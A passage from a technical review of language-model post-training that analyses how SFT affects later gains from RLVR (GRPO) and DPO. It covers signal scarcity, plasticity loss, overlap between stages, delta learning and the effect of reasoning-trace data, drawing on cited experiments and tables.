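With groups of eight, this variance is 0.219 at p = 0.5 and 0.017 at p = 0.02, about a thirteenth as much. Aphale and Liu (2026) prove in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that the expected squared size of the update on a prompt is at most a constant times this variance, as long as the training step does not divide by the standard deviation.

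All eight rewards in a group are identical, leaving no signal, with probability (1 − p)⁸ + p⁸, where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is under 1% at p = 0.5 and 85% at p = 0.02. For small p, the p⁸ term is negligible, so the probability reaches one half when (1 − p)⁸ = 1/2, or p = 1 − 2^(−1/8) ≈ 0.083. By symmetry, it also reaches one half near p = 0.917. Most groups are entirely wrong below 8.3% and entirely right above 91.7%. Larger groups help slowly, since doubling the group size roughly halves the lower threshold.

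An earlier stage can therefore change a later stage's gain in either direction. If it raises pass rates on prompts from 2% to 30%, reinforcement learning gets far more training signal, and the interaction tends to be positive. If it raises them from 60% to 95%, two thirds of the groups become uninformative, and the interaction tends to be negative. Near 100%, the gain in points shrinks because the scale leaves little room for improvement and few groups provide signal. Near 0%, signal is also scarce, although the model has almost the whole scale left to gain.

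Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, shows both ends with a task built from two simple operations, rotating a five-digit string by one place and adding three to its first digit. SFT first taught small models each operation separately. Some models then saw 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the operations, and all of them went through the same 150 GRPO updates. The pass@1 scores on new combinations were:

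| Model | Combined examples in SFT | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 23.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% | 98.9% | 2.9 |

GRPO did not improve the Qwen model's score without the extra 100 examples, but raised it by nearly 39 points with them. The same idea appears in earlier work on reinforcement learning with other rewards. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) found that a brief SFT phase on as few as 1% of the inputs could make up for rewards that barely varied, but a higher learning rate or an entropy bonus did not.

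If a model starts at exactly zero and stays there, the cause could be a lack of training signal or the effect of scale, because multiplying odds of zero also gives zero. One of Qu's Gemma models had seen no combined examples and solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but GRPO still brought it to 47.6%. According to the training logs, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before GRPO, and those rare successes were apparently enough to start learning. A zero on the test set therefore doesn't mean that the training set has no signal.

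The thresholds also apply to single prompts, and average scores overstate the signal. The probability of identical rewards is a convex function of p, so for a given average success rate it is lowest when all prompts are equally difficult. The 85% at an average of 2% is therefore a minimum. A lack of signal doesn't explain every poor run. The longest-trained Qwen checkpoint that Aphale and Liu tested started at 18.7%, above the threshold, and fell to 2% during GRPO. Something else must have started that fall, though a lack of signal may have kept the score at 2%.

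Training recipes can weaken the link between p and the signal. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning models, found that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make updates excessively large on extremely hard or easy prompts. In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues apply a difficulty filter before training, then discard groups with identical rewards during training and sample more until the batch is full. This keeps the number of useful groups per update constant, but the number of groups a run must generate still depends on p. At p = 0.02, it has to generate about seven groups to find one with mixed rewards.

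If a lack of training signal explains the smaller gain, the share of groups with mixed rewards should be low from the start of the weaker run. Larger groups or prompts of suitable difficulty for that checkpoint should also restore the gain. Neither change would help if the model had nothing left to learn from the later stage.

### The data the model generates

An SFT stage trains on the same examples whatever checkpoint it starts from. But in RLVR the model trains on answers it generates itself, so the training data depends on the starting checkpoint even when the prompts are identical.

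At the optimum of training with a KL penalty, two correct answers to the same prompt keep the probability ratio they had in the starting model, because they have equal rewards and training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. If SFT leaves a model nine times as likely to solve an equation by algebra as by trial and error, and both methods work, the ideal RLVR run keeps that nine-to-one preference. Two checkpoints with equal pass@1 could therefore reach equal scores on the training problems by different methods, and differ on harder problems where only one of the methods works.

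Acikgoz and colleagues ran RLVR on versions of a 4B Qwen model that had first been trained either with SFT on a teacher's solutions or with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects the student's own answers. Before RLVR, the two sets of checkpoints had overlapping entropies and similar accuracy, with the SFT checkpoints slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps of the same GRPO procedure, the distilled models scored 38.5% to 43.1% and the SFT models 33.4% to 36.8%.

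The models started from similar scores, so the scoring scale probably doesn't explain a gap this consistent. Their entropies also overlapped, which is evidence against a simple lack of variety in the answers. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that distillation had already trained the student on the kind of answers that RLVR would later sample. That is plausible, but the SFT models might instead have become harder to change.

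Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea of mismatched data more directly. SFT examples often come from another model, whose solutions may follow steps that the student would seldom take. Training on those steps teaches the student paths that reinforcement learning will rarely revisit. Zhang and colleagues kept the SFT examples but gave less weight to a token when the student was unlikely to continue the way the example does. In the largest improvement they report on logic puzzles, a 1.7B Qwen model scored 38.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.1% when ordinary SFT on the same examples preceded the same reinforcement learning. The match between the SFT data and the student clearly mattered, although the reweighting may also have changed other properties of the checkpoint.

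A cleaner test would train two checkpoints on the same pool of answers in the later stage. If their gains become equal, the original difference came from the data they generated, and if one still gains less, the difference lies in the model. In their check on Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained the SFT model on the DPO model's prompts, but each model still wrote its own answers.

### Overlap and loss of adaptability

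When two stages teach the same thing, the second adds less. When Acikgoz and colleagues distilled larger teachers into 1.5B Qwen students, those that started from the base model gained about 19 points, while those that started from the instruction-tuned version gained about 2.5. The instruction-tuned students had presumably already learned much of the material.

Another of their experiments provides all four scores needed to calculate an interaction. Distillation alone brought a 4B student to 29.2%. Adding a short SFT warm-up for the student raised the result to 35.3%, improving the teacher with RLVR raised it to 42.2%, and making both changes raised it to 43.8%. The warm-up added 6.1 points with the original teacher and 1.6 with the improved one, so the interaction is −4.5 points. The interaction is also negative in log-odds, where the warm-up's gain falls from 0.28 to 0.07, so the percentage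 scale doesn't fully explain it. The improvements from the two changes seem to overlap. However, the warm-up examples in the combined run came from the improved teacher, so the warm-up was not exactly the same stage in both cases.

An earlier stage can also reduce a later stage's gain by lowering the model's plasticity, which is its capacity to learn from further training. Benchmark scores do not measure plasticity.

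The two explanations predict different final scores. Suppose RLVR takes a model from 40 to 60, and an earlier stage first raises that model to 55. If the stages overlap, RLVR should still reach about 60, for a gain of 5. If the earlier stage has made the model rigid, RLVR might stop at 57. RLVR's gain is small in both cases, but in the second the model would have scored higher without the earlier stage.

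A low final score doesn't prove that a model is rigid, though. Acikgoz and colleagues also trained a student with RLVR to 38.5% accuracy before distilling the teacher into it, and distillation lowered its accuracy to 28.4%. The student's answers kept moving closer to the teacher's as its accuracy fell, so it was still able to change, but the later stage overwrote what it had learned in the earlier one.

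Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, isolated plasticity using pairs of identical copies of a 0.6B Qwen model. The copies played a game in which they gave two answers in a row. In each pair, one copy usually earned a reward for one particular sequence of answers, while the other received exactly the same rewards regardless of what it answered. Schulz then reset the optimiser, so that only the weights carried over, and trained both copies on a new task. The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved by 4.0 points more than the others (95% interval 2.8 to 5.2) and did better in all eight pairs.

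However, the twins had practised different answers. The copies with meaningful rewards gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, while their twins gave it in only 634. Replaying those answers to a copy that received no rewards reproduced much of the advantage. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on the same prewritten answers, in the same order, with the same number of rewards. The copy whose rewards matched its answers again learned the new task faster. This shows that training history can affect later learning even when the practised answers are the same, though the size of the effect may not carry over to real pipelines because the game is tiny and only part of the network was trainable.

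At a larger scale, *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of rigidity after very long SFT. A 4B model trained for 2 passes through the SFT data averaged 10.8 on maths tests, and reinforcement learning raised that to 20.0. A model trained for 32 passes started at 11.8, but the same reinforcement learning raised it only to 17.5. The 32-pass model had larger gradients but its weights moved less, and a shortage of signal would not produce that pattern. Moving its weights halfway back towards the base model before reinforcement learning raised its final score to 19.3. This also restored much of its entropy, so the result doesn't show whether the weights or the lack of varied answers had limited its gain.

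*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that GPT-style models eventually lost plasticity during long training on text, and that adding parameters delayed the loss with diminishing returns. Post-training is usually much shorter, so it is unclear how soon plasticity loss would matter there.

### Which mechanism fits the LiveCodeBench result?

RLVR's effect on LiveCodeBench changed direction in the four-way Olmo 3 comparison, so rescaling the average cannot remove that interaction. Overlap and a lack of signal do not explain the drop after DPO, because both would leave the score roughly unchanged.

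The drop may not be repeatable, since the released 7B model scored 75.2, almost the same as the score after DPO. Using the released model's score, RLVR added 0.14 in log-odds without DPO and less than 0.01 with it. Because this difference remains in log-odds, the percentage scale cannot explain it, at least for the average. A shortage of signal is also a less likely explanation than usual, because the recipe filters out easy prompts and refills its batches.

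Overlap fits the released model's score best. If it is the right explanation, the programming problems that RLVR taught the SFT model to solve should mostly be ones that the DPO model could already solve. Comparing the models' answers to each problem could show whether this is true, but average scores can't.

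## Do DPO gains shrink on stronger SFT models?

If SFT and DPO teach some of the same things, DPO should add less to a model that has already had good SFT. A gain measured on a weak SFT model would then overstate what DPO does for a strong one. Some experiments fit this hypothesis, but in others DPO helps more after SFT than before it, or improves a model that further SFT makes worse. The results also depend heavily on the choice of response pairs.

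### Every pair starts with the same weight

For a prompt x with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

L = −log σ(βm), where m = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the frozen reference model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β controls how quickly the loss falls as m grows. The margin m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one.

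At the first step the model is still identical to its reference, the SFT checkpoint, so both ratios are 1 and m is zero for every pair. The gradient of the loss is

−β σ(−βm) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)],

where σ(−βm) acts as the pair's weight. At the first step it is σ(0) = 1/2, however good the SFT model is. Suppose one SFT model is 1,000 times more likely to produce the chosen response than the rejected one, and another is 1,000 times less likely. Both start with a margin of zero and a weight of one half. Pairs that the SFT model already ranks correctly therefore count as much as pairs it ranks wrongly. GRPO is different, because a prompt that the model always solves gives it no signal.

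Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, argue that DPO is sensitive to SFT because SFT determines where the model starts on the loss surface, and the gradients vary across that surface. Their formulas agree with the calculation above, since the derivatives with respect to the two probability ratios are −β/2 and β/2 when both ratios are 1. But to plot the surface, they set both reference probabilities to 1, which removes the reference model. With the reference model in place, every SFT model starts where both ratios are 1.

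A stronger model can still gain less for other reasons. It may have little room left to improve on the benchmark, or little left to learn from the pairs. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit (the raw score behind the probability) is 1 − p. This is 0.5 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%, so a model that is nearly certain of the chosen response barely moves towards it. Training runs can also start to differ from each other after the first step, because a pair's weight falls as its margin m grows. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.27 when m reaches 10.

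### Evidence for shrinking gains

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. SFT brought its accuracy to 89.87%, and DPO then raised it to 90.05%. They also tried LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. SFT with LoRA reached 87.70%, and DPO added 0.78 points, compared with 0.18 after full SFT.

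The gain after the weaker SFT is also nearly four times as large in log-odds, so the percentage scale does not explain the difference. However, the LoRA comparison changes both the training method and the quality of the SFT checkpoint.

Feng and Yang also started DPO from an earlier checkpoint of full SFT, after three passes through the data instead of nine. The resulting model scored 89.77%. They don't report the checkpoint's score before DPO, but a three-pass SFT run elsewhere in the study reached 89.24%. If the checkpoint scored about the same, DPO added roughly 0.5 points, again more than the 0.18 points it added to the later checkpoint. Feng and Yang ran each setting only once, and 0.18 points is only about 73 of the 40,430 question pairs in the development set. They also used that set to pick the best checkpoint.

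The task itself also makes overlap likely. The chosen response is the correct label and the rejected response is the wrong one. Feng and Yang's printed DPO loss has no reference model, so it reduces to

−log σ(β[log p(correct) − log p(wrong)]).

With only two possible labels, the SFT loss is the same expression with β = 1, so DPO here amounts to further SFT on the same examples with a rescaled loss. That would explain why DPO alone reached 89.46%.

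Without a reference model, pairs also no longer start with a weight of one half. At the study's β of 0.2, a pair's starting weight is 0.39 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and 0.29 if the probability is 99%. This version of the loss produces some shrinkage by itself, so the result may not carry over to standard DPO.

An earlier study used a more realistic task. Al Nahian and Kavuluru (2024), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension with Encoder-Decoder Models Enhanced by Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models to answer questions about radiology reports by quoting the relevant words. They compared plain T5 models with Flan-T5, a version that had already been through instruction tuning on a large collection of other tasks. All the models then had SFT on the same clinical questions. F1 measures how well the words in the model's answer match those in the correct one:

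| Model | F1 after SFT | Best F1 after DPO | Best gain | Gain with rule-based pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large (0.77B) | 71.10 | 71.62 | +0.52 | +0.26 |
| T5-3B | 72.29 | 75.18 | +2.89 | +1.74 |
| Flan-T5-3B | 76.38 | 77.48 | +1.10 | +1.02 |

After SFT alone, Flan-T5 already scored 1.2 points above the best DPO version of plain T5, and it then gained less from DPO than the plain model of the same size did. The best gains slightly exaggerate this contrast because they are based on the highest test score from three sets of pairs, and some of those pairs came from the models' own mistakes. The last column is a fairer comparison because every model trained on the same pairs, with rejected answers that Al Nahian and Kavuluru generated by fixed rules.

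With those pairs, the two 3B models' gains differ by 0.7 points, or about six fully correct answers out of 894. The difference is larger on the development set, where T5-3B gained 1.67 points and Flan-T5 lost 0.07. The starting score can't be the whole explanation, though, because T5-large started lowest and gained least. Al Nahian and Kavuluru attribute this to its smaller size.

### DPO sometimes needs SFT first

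*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) points the other way. It compares SFT and DPO on pretrained 7B models and on their instruction-tuned versions. With helpfulness data from BeaverTails, a preference dataset, the models had these win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval:

| Starting model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, pretrained | 7.1% | 3.6% |
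| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 8.1% | 15.3% |
| LLaMA-1, pretrained | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna (instruction-tuned LLaMA-1) | 8.8% | 11.9% |

DPO did better than SFT on both instruction-tuned models and worse on both pretrained ones. These figures compare the two training methods on each model, but they don't measure conditional gains, which would require each model's score before training.

A toxicity test does include the starting scores. A separate model rated responses to 1,000 prompts likely to provoke toxic text, and higher ratings mean less toxicity. DPO raised the instruction-tuned Mistral's rating from 1.27 to 2.17 but lowered the pretrained model's from 1.26 to −9.38. On this measure, instruction tuning and DPO have a large positive interaction.

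The paper suggests that DPO relies on the model as an implicit reward model, and that pretrained models are poor at this role. But at the first step, the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), is zero for every response from any model, so the problem must develop during training. It also depends on the preference pairs. When the same pretrained Mistral was trained on helpfulness pairs from another dataset, HH-RLHF, its toxicity rating rose to 3.23. With those pairs, DPO also beat SFT on AlpacaEval for both pretrained models.

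These results compare models with and without instruction tuning, rather than models with weaker and stronger SFT, so they are compatible with shrinking gains. DPO's gain could rise as SFT teaches a model to follow instructions, then fall as the model improves further.

### The gap between the two responses

DPO may still improve a model after further SFT has stopped helping. Ettinger and colleagues started with the Olmo 3 Think SFT checkpoint, which averaged 70.3, and tried two ways of training it further on the same responses from a 32B Qwen model. More SFT on these responses lowered the average to 64.5. DPO, which paired each of them with a much weaker model's response, raised it to 72.9.

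Ettinger and colleagues based this recipe on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The hypothesis is that some preference pairs can improve a model even when neither response is better than what the model already produces, because the model learns from the delta, the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. Preference tuning on such a pair could then take the model beyond the quality of the chosen response, even though SFT on that response would be useless or harmful.

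The DPO gradient may explain why this can work. It subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen response's, so features they share, such as a common style or mistake, partly cancel. SFT has no such subtraction, so the model learns to imitate the chosen response's faults along with its strengths.

Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on something easy to count. They treated the number of bold section headings as the quality to improve, and trained a 3B Llama model that wrote 5.9 headings per response on average:

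| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |

No response in the DPO runs had more than three headings, but the model learned to write far more than three when the chosen response had one more heading than the rejected response. Without that difference, almost nothing changed.

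The effect was much smaller for general quality. When Geng and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model to prefer its own responses over the 3B model's, its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own responses lowered it to 62.7.

Geng and colleagues then applied the method to the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3. After training to prefer responses from a 3B Qwen model over those from a 1.5B one, the checkpoint matched the full Tülu 3 model's average score on 11 benchmarks. The original Tülu 3 recipe used responses from much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge. They found that the chosen responses could not be much worse than the starting model's own, but above that threshold, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered most.

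They also trained two Llama models on the same pairs, which came from models weaker than either. DPO raised the 3B model from 57.8 to 59.0 and the 8B model from 63.9 to 64.5, so the stronger model gained half as much. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 8B model's average by 7.8 points and the 3B model's by 3.8. The models also differ in size, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the higher starting score caused the smaller gain.

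Olmo 3 doesn't quite fit the hypothesis as stated, because its chosen responses came from a stronger model. The 32B Qwen model outscores Olmo's 7B SFT checkpoint on all 17 benchmarks Ettinger and colleagues report. Continued SFT may have hurt for some other reason, such as a mismatch between Qwen's reasoning traces and those the model had already learned. Still, the result shows that a model can stop benefiting from imitating certain responses and yet improve when they are used as the chosen responses in DPO.

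### Limits of delta learning

The hypothesis is only that useful pairs exist. It doesn't predict which pairs will help a particular model, or by how much. The headings experiment also shows that DPO can overshoot. At 81 headings per response, the model was turning nearly every word into a heading, which scores well on the chosen measure but makes the text useless.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, tested delta learning on Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training. They generated pairs from several families of weaker models and assumed that the larger model in each pair gave the better answer. This rule is noisy because the smaller model is sometimes right when the larger one is wrong. Still, the best single set of pairs raised the model's average on four reasoning benchmarks by 4.7 points, so a strong starting model doesn't rule out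 a large gain.

But when Sun and colleagues trained on several sets of pairs one after another, the model finished below its original score. Training on each set separately and merging the weight changes raised the average by 6.8 points.

DPO also damaged an ability the starting model already had. In early tests on search tasks, where the model alternates between reasoning and looking things up, DPO lowered the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%. Switching to ORPO, a preference method that includes an SFT term, restored it to 97%. A strong SFT model has more of these abilities to lose, so its net gain from DPO could shrink even if it still learns something useful from the preference pairs.

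### Does any of this evidence isolate SFT strength?

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this directly in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* by varying only the amount of SFT data. They trained seven SFT checkpoints from the same 8B Llama base model, using between 1% and 100% of UltraChat (about 208,000 conversations). They then ran DPO on the same preference pairs from each checkpoint and from the base model.

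The final AlpacaEval scores levelled off at about 10% of the SFT data, after reaching at least 95% of the full-data score. This doesn't show whether DPO's gain shrank. The gain shrank if the SFT checkpoints kept improving beyond 10%, but stayed about the same if they levelled off too. Gorbatovski and colleagues also chose the DPO settings using a checkpoint trained on all the SFT data, which may have put the other checkpoints at a disadvantage.

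Their main experiments report scores before and after DPO for two SFT models. One was fine-tuned on UltraChat and the other on the chosen responses from UltraFeedback, which also supplied the DPO pairs for both. On ArenaHard, a test of difficult chat prompts, the UltraChat model rose from 2.6 to 19.0 and the UltraFeedback model from 3.5 to 17.5. The UltraChat model started lower and gained more (16.4 points against 14.0), but the confidence intervals of the final scores overlap. Which SFT model counts as stronger also depends on the benchmark, since the UltraChat model scored higher on AlpacaEval before DPO, at 10.3 to 6.7.

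The other comparisons change something besides SFT strength:

| Comparison | DPO's gain from the stronger start | DPO's gain from the weaker start | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Yang, accuracy | +0.18 | +0.78 | Full training or LoRA |
| Al Nahian and Kavuluru, 3B models, F1 with rule-based pairs | +1.02 | +1.74 | Earlier instruction tuning |
| Geng and colleagues, benchmark average | +0.6 | +1.2 | Model size |

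All three point towards smaller gains from stronger starting models, which gives the hypothesis some support. But the differences are small, and in each case the other change could have caused them. Olmo 3 and the headings experiment keep the starting model the same and change the training method or the pairs, so they show that the gap within pairs matters, but not how its value changes as SFT improves.

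A direct test would save several checkpoints from one SFT run, train each with DPO on the same pairs, and compare scores before and after DPO. It would also need to tune the DPO settings for each checkpoint and repeat the runs with different seeds. Feng and Yang's comparison of three and nine passes of SFT is closest to this design, but it used a very small model, one run per setting, and a task where SFT and DPO teach almost the same thing.

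## How does the SFT data change what RLVR adds?

The DPO comparisons mostly varied how strong the SFT model was, while RLVR experiments more often change what the SFT examples contain and keep the reinforcement learning the same. A single pair of such runs can support the claim that RLVR's gain varies with the SFT data. Showing that RLVR does not work at all without certain SFT data requires a run that fails when those data are missing.

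A larger gain from RLVR doesn't necessarily mean better SFT data. Suppose a change to the data lowers the model's score by d points before RLVR and by e points after it. RLVR's gain then changes by d − e. If RLVR repairs all the damage, e is zero and the gain grows by d, although the finished model is no better. The gain stays the same if the damage does, and shrinks only if the damage grows during RLVR.

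### Long and short reasoning traces

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on two kinds of worked solutions: long traces that include checking, backtracking and second attempts, and short ones that go straight to the answer. Both sets covered the same 7,500 MATH training problems and included only solutions with correct answers. All the checkpoints then went through the same RLVR stage, which used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO.

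On MATH-500, SFT on short traces levelled off below 55%, and RLVR then left the score almost unchanged. SFT on long traces passed 70% with the most data, and RLVR could then add more than 3 points. The long-trace model gained more despite having less room to improve, so the percentage scale doesn't explain the difference.

The traces differed in source as well as length. The long ones came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and the short ones from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. The reward also depended on answer length, and Yeo and colleagues had developed it on models trained with long traces, so it may have suited those models better.

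A second experiment compared two sets of long traces. Yeo and colleagues distilled one set from QwQ and assembled the other by prompting models for separate steps such as "decompose" and "reflection", then joining the pieces. The scores before and after RLVR were:

| Benchmark | SFT on assembled traces | SFT on distilled traces |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 48.2 → 52.4 (+4.2) | 54.1 → 59.4 (+5.3) |
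| AIME 2024 | 2.9 → 2.7 (−0.2) | 3.5 → 4.0 (+0.5) |
| TheoremQA (university-level science and maths) | 21.0 → 21.0 (0.0) | 21.8 → 25.2 (+3.4) |
| MMLU-Pro, 1,000 questions (general knowledge and reasoning) | 18.1 → 19.2 (+1.1) | 32.0 → 34.6 (+2.6) |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that RLVR significantly improves only the model trained on distilled traces. This overstates the result on MATH-500, where the other model gained 4.2 points. The difference between the models is clearer on the other three benchmarks, which are less similar to the training problems. Long traces with correct final answers are therefore not all equally useful.

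The SFT data that give RLVR the largest gain may not give the best finished model. In another comparison, Yeo and colleagues ran SFT on long traces for MATH problems, long traces for questions from the web, or an even mixture of the two. RLVR on MATH problems then raised the average score from 27.9 to 30.8 after MATH traces, from 26.3 to 28.1 after web traces, and from 30.8 to 32.1 after the mixture. The mixture had the smallest gain, 1.3 points, but the highest final score.

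Small models may need many long traces before they benefit. *Through the Valley* (Luo, Li et al., 2025) trained instruction-tuned Qwen models of 0.5B to 3B parameters on 8,000 or 128,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, then applied the same GRPO procedure. Compared with baseline models that skipped this SFT stage, those trained on 8,000 traces scored lower throughout RLVR, while those trained on 128,000 finished well ahead. At 0.5B, the model trained on 128,000 traces started below the baseline, but RLVR raised its score by more than 60% in relative terms, to 13% above the baseline.

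Luo and colleagues attribute the damage to errors that build up over longer answers. After training on 8,000 traces, the Qwen models re-examined their own work in about 75% of answers, up from under 5%. On simple arithmetic, the 7B model's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600 while its accuracy fell by 30%. The models seem to have copied the style of long reasoning before they could use it well.

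The two SFT runs differed in batch size and number of passes through the data, as well as in number of traces. The smaller run used batches of 8 for four passes, or about 4,000 updates, and the larger one used batches of 128 for three passes, or about 3,000 updates. Each update in the smaller run was based on far fewer examples, and noisy updates may have caused some of the damage.

The pattern also appears in models that use tools. *ASTER* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning after SFT on each of three datasets: 22,000 trajectories with at most one tool call, 37,000 with at most five, and 4,000 with at least nine. After SFT on trajectories with few calls, the model used tools mainly for quick checks, which limited later improvement. SFT on trajectories with many calls encouraged sustained tool use and led to better results, even though that dataset was the smallest.

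### SFT on wrong reasoning

Most developers discard SFT examples that reach a wrong answer. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how much this matters for a model that will go through RLVR. They inserted errors into solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and carried each error through the later steps. They varied the type of error, its position, the share of corrupted examples and whether the final answer was also wrong, which gave 361 SFT datasets including the original. A 1B OLMo 2 model trained on each one and then went through GRPO with correct answers as the reward. The main results are pass@2 scores:

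| SFT data | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% | 17.10 |
| All solutions corrupted (average) | 13.80% | about 60% | about 46 |

Here d is about 30 points and e is at most 0.5. Checkpoint subtraction would make GRPO's contribution look nearly three times as large after SFT on the corrupted data, even though the finished models are almost equally good. Even with the worst dataset, the final score was only 1.83 points lower than with the original solutions.

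Across the datasets, Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO. This is unsurprising when the final scores barely differ. It also means that GRPO's gain was almost entirely determined by the starting score, since the gain is a nearly constant final score minus the starting score. (*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) gives the same warning about trusting high SFT scores, but for ordinary SFT data.)

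Misra and colleagues infer that SFT mainly teaches the form of an answer and that GRPO then finds reasoning that works. To test this, they replaced the solutions with three-line examples of simple addition. After SFT on eight such examples with wrong sums, GRPO reached 69.30%, compared with 35.00% without SFT.

Some of that gap is probably due to answer format, because the grader accepted an answer only after a particular marker. With 32 attempts per problem, the model without SFT solved 80.1%, and SFT of any kind added less than 10 points. The model could therefore solve most of the problems without SFT, but not reliably in the required form. The advantage over full solutions is also less certain than it looks from the 69.30% score. Eight correct additions led to only 60.93%, and it is hard to see why wrong sums would help more. With so few examples, the choice of examples or the training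 seed may greatly affect the score.

Studies of other tasks also found that the behaviours shown in SFT data can matter more than whether the answers are correct. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (Jin, Paladugu and Xiong, 2025) trained search agents on two sets of trajectories that showed four useful habits, such as checking sources and recovering from mistakes. Each set had 20,000 training steps, but one contained only correct final answers and the other only wrong ones. After the same RLVR stage, the two models performed about equally well. Selecting trajectories for correct answers without selecting for these habits worked less well, and only 28% of those trajectories showed error recovery. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) had already reported equal results from correct and incorrect solutions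 that contained the right behaviours.

SFT that teaches a new format can lower the score before RLVR even when nothing is wrong with the data. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), a 4B model scored 62.9% when prompted to use tools. SFT on a new way of reasoning through code lowered its score to 48.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 78.0%. The two stages together added 15.1 points, about half of the 29.9 points attributed to reinforcement learning when the score after SFT is subtracted from the final score.

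Misra and colleagues' models recovered from SFT on corrupted solutions, but Luo and colleagues' smallest datasets of long traces caused lasting damage. The corrupted solutions kept the layout and length of good ones, so GRPO mainly had to correct the content. The long traces changed how the models wrote and made their answers much longer, which gave them more chances to make mistakes. Misra and colleagues also continued GRPO until performance levelled off, which gave their models more time to recover.

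### Component skills before composite problems

SFT can also teach the parts of a task and leave RLVR to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented biographies, whose facts no model could have seen in pretraining. Composite questions required two component skills, recalling facts learned in training and using new facts given in the prompt. For example, a model asked for the job of an editor's business partner might find the editor in the prompt and recall the partner from memory.

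Cheng and colleagues trained some models on the component skills and others directly on composite questions, then ran GRPO on composite questions. They tested the models on familiar question patterns, on new combinations of familiar relations, and on relations absent from the training questions:

| Model and SFT data | Familiar patterns | New combinations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, components | 26.79 → 82.01 (+55.22) | 26.86 → 66.71 (+39.85) | 22.44 → 50.54 (+28.10) |
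| Qwen2.5-1.5B, composite | 71.85 → 79.25 (+7.40) | 60.21 → 67.42 (+7.21) | 26.14 → 33.12 (+6.98) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, components | 14.85 → 74.85 (+60.00) | 20.42 → 58.80 (+38.38) | 20.81 → 36.93 (+16.12) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, composite | 51.33 → 83.75 (+32.42) | 40.95 → 71.52 (+30.57) | 10.46 → 17.10 (+6.64) |

The results on unseen relations are the most informative because the two Qwen models started within 4 points of each other but finished 17 points apart. Three repeats with different seeds gave a similar gap, with averages of 48.80 and 31.52. On familiar patterns, the composite model had already learned most of the task during SFT, so much of the difference in gain reflects its higher starting score.

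Pass@k results suggest that GRPO did more than make the component-trained Qwen model more consistent. The model still outperformed its SFT checkpoint at 512 attempts per question. After composite SFT, the SFT checkpoint matched the GRPO-trained model within about 32 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues call component skills a strict prerequisite for this kind of learning. When they taught only one of the two skills, the same GRPO stage no longer produced good results at all three levels. Two models trained on small amounts of composite data matched the component-trained model's starting score but gained very little, so the starting score alone can't explain the result.

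Still, the evidence for a strict requirement is mixed. On Llama, the model trained on composite questions gained over 30 points on familiar patterns and new combinations, and finished ahead on both. SFT on a mixture of component and composite questions reached 43.25 on unseen relations without reinforcement learning, compared with 50.87 for component SFT followed by GRPO in the same set of experiments.

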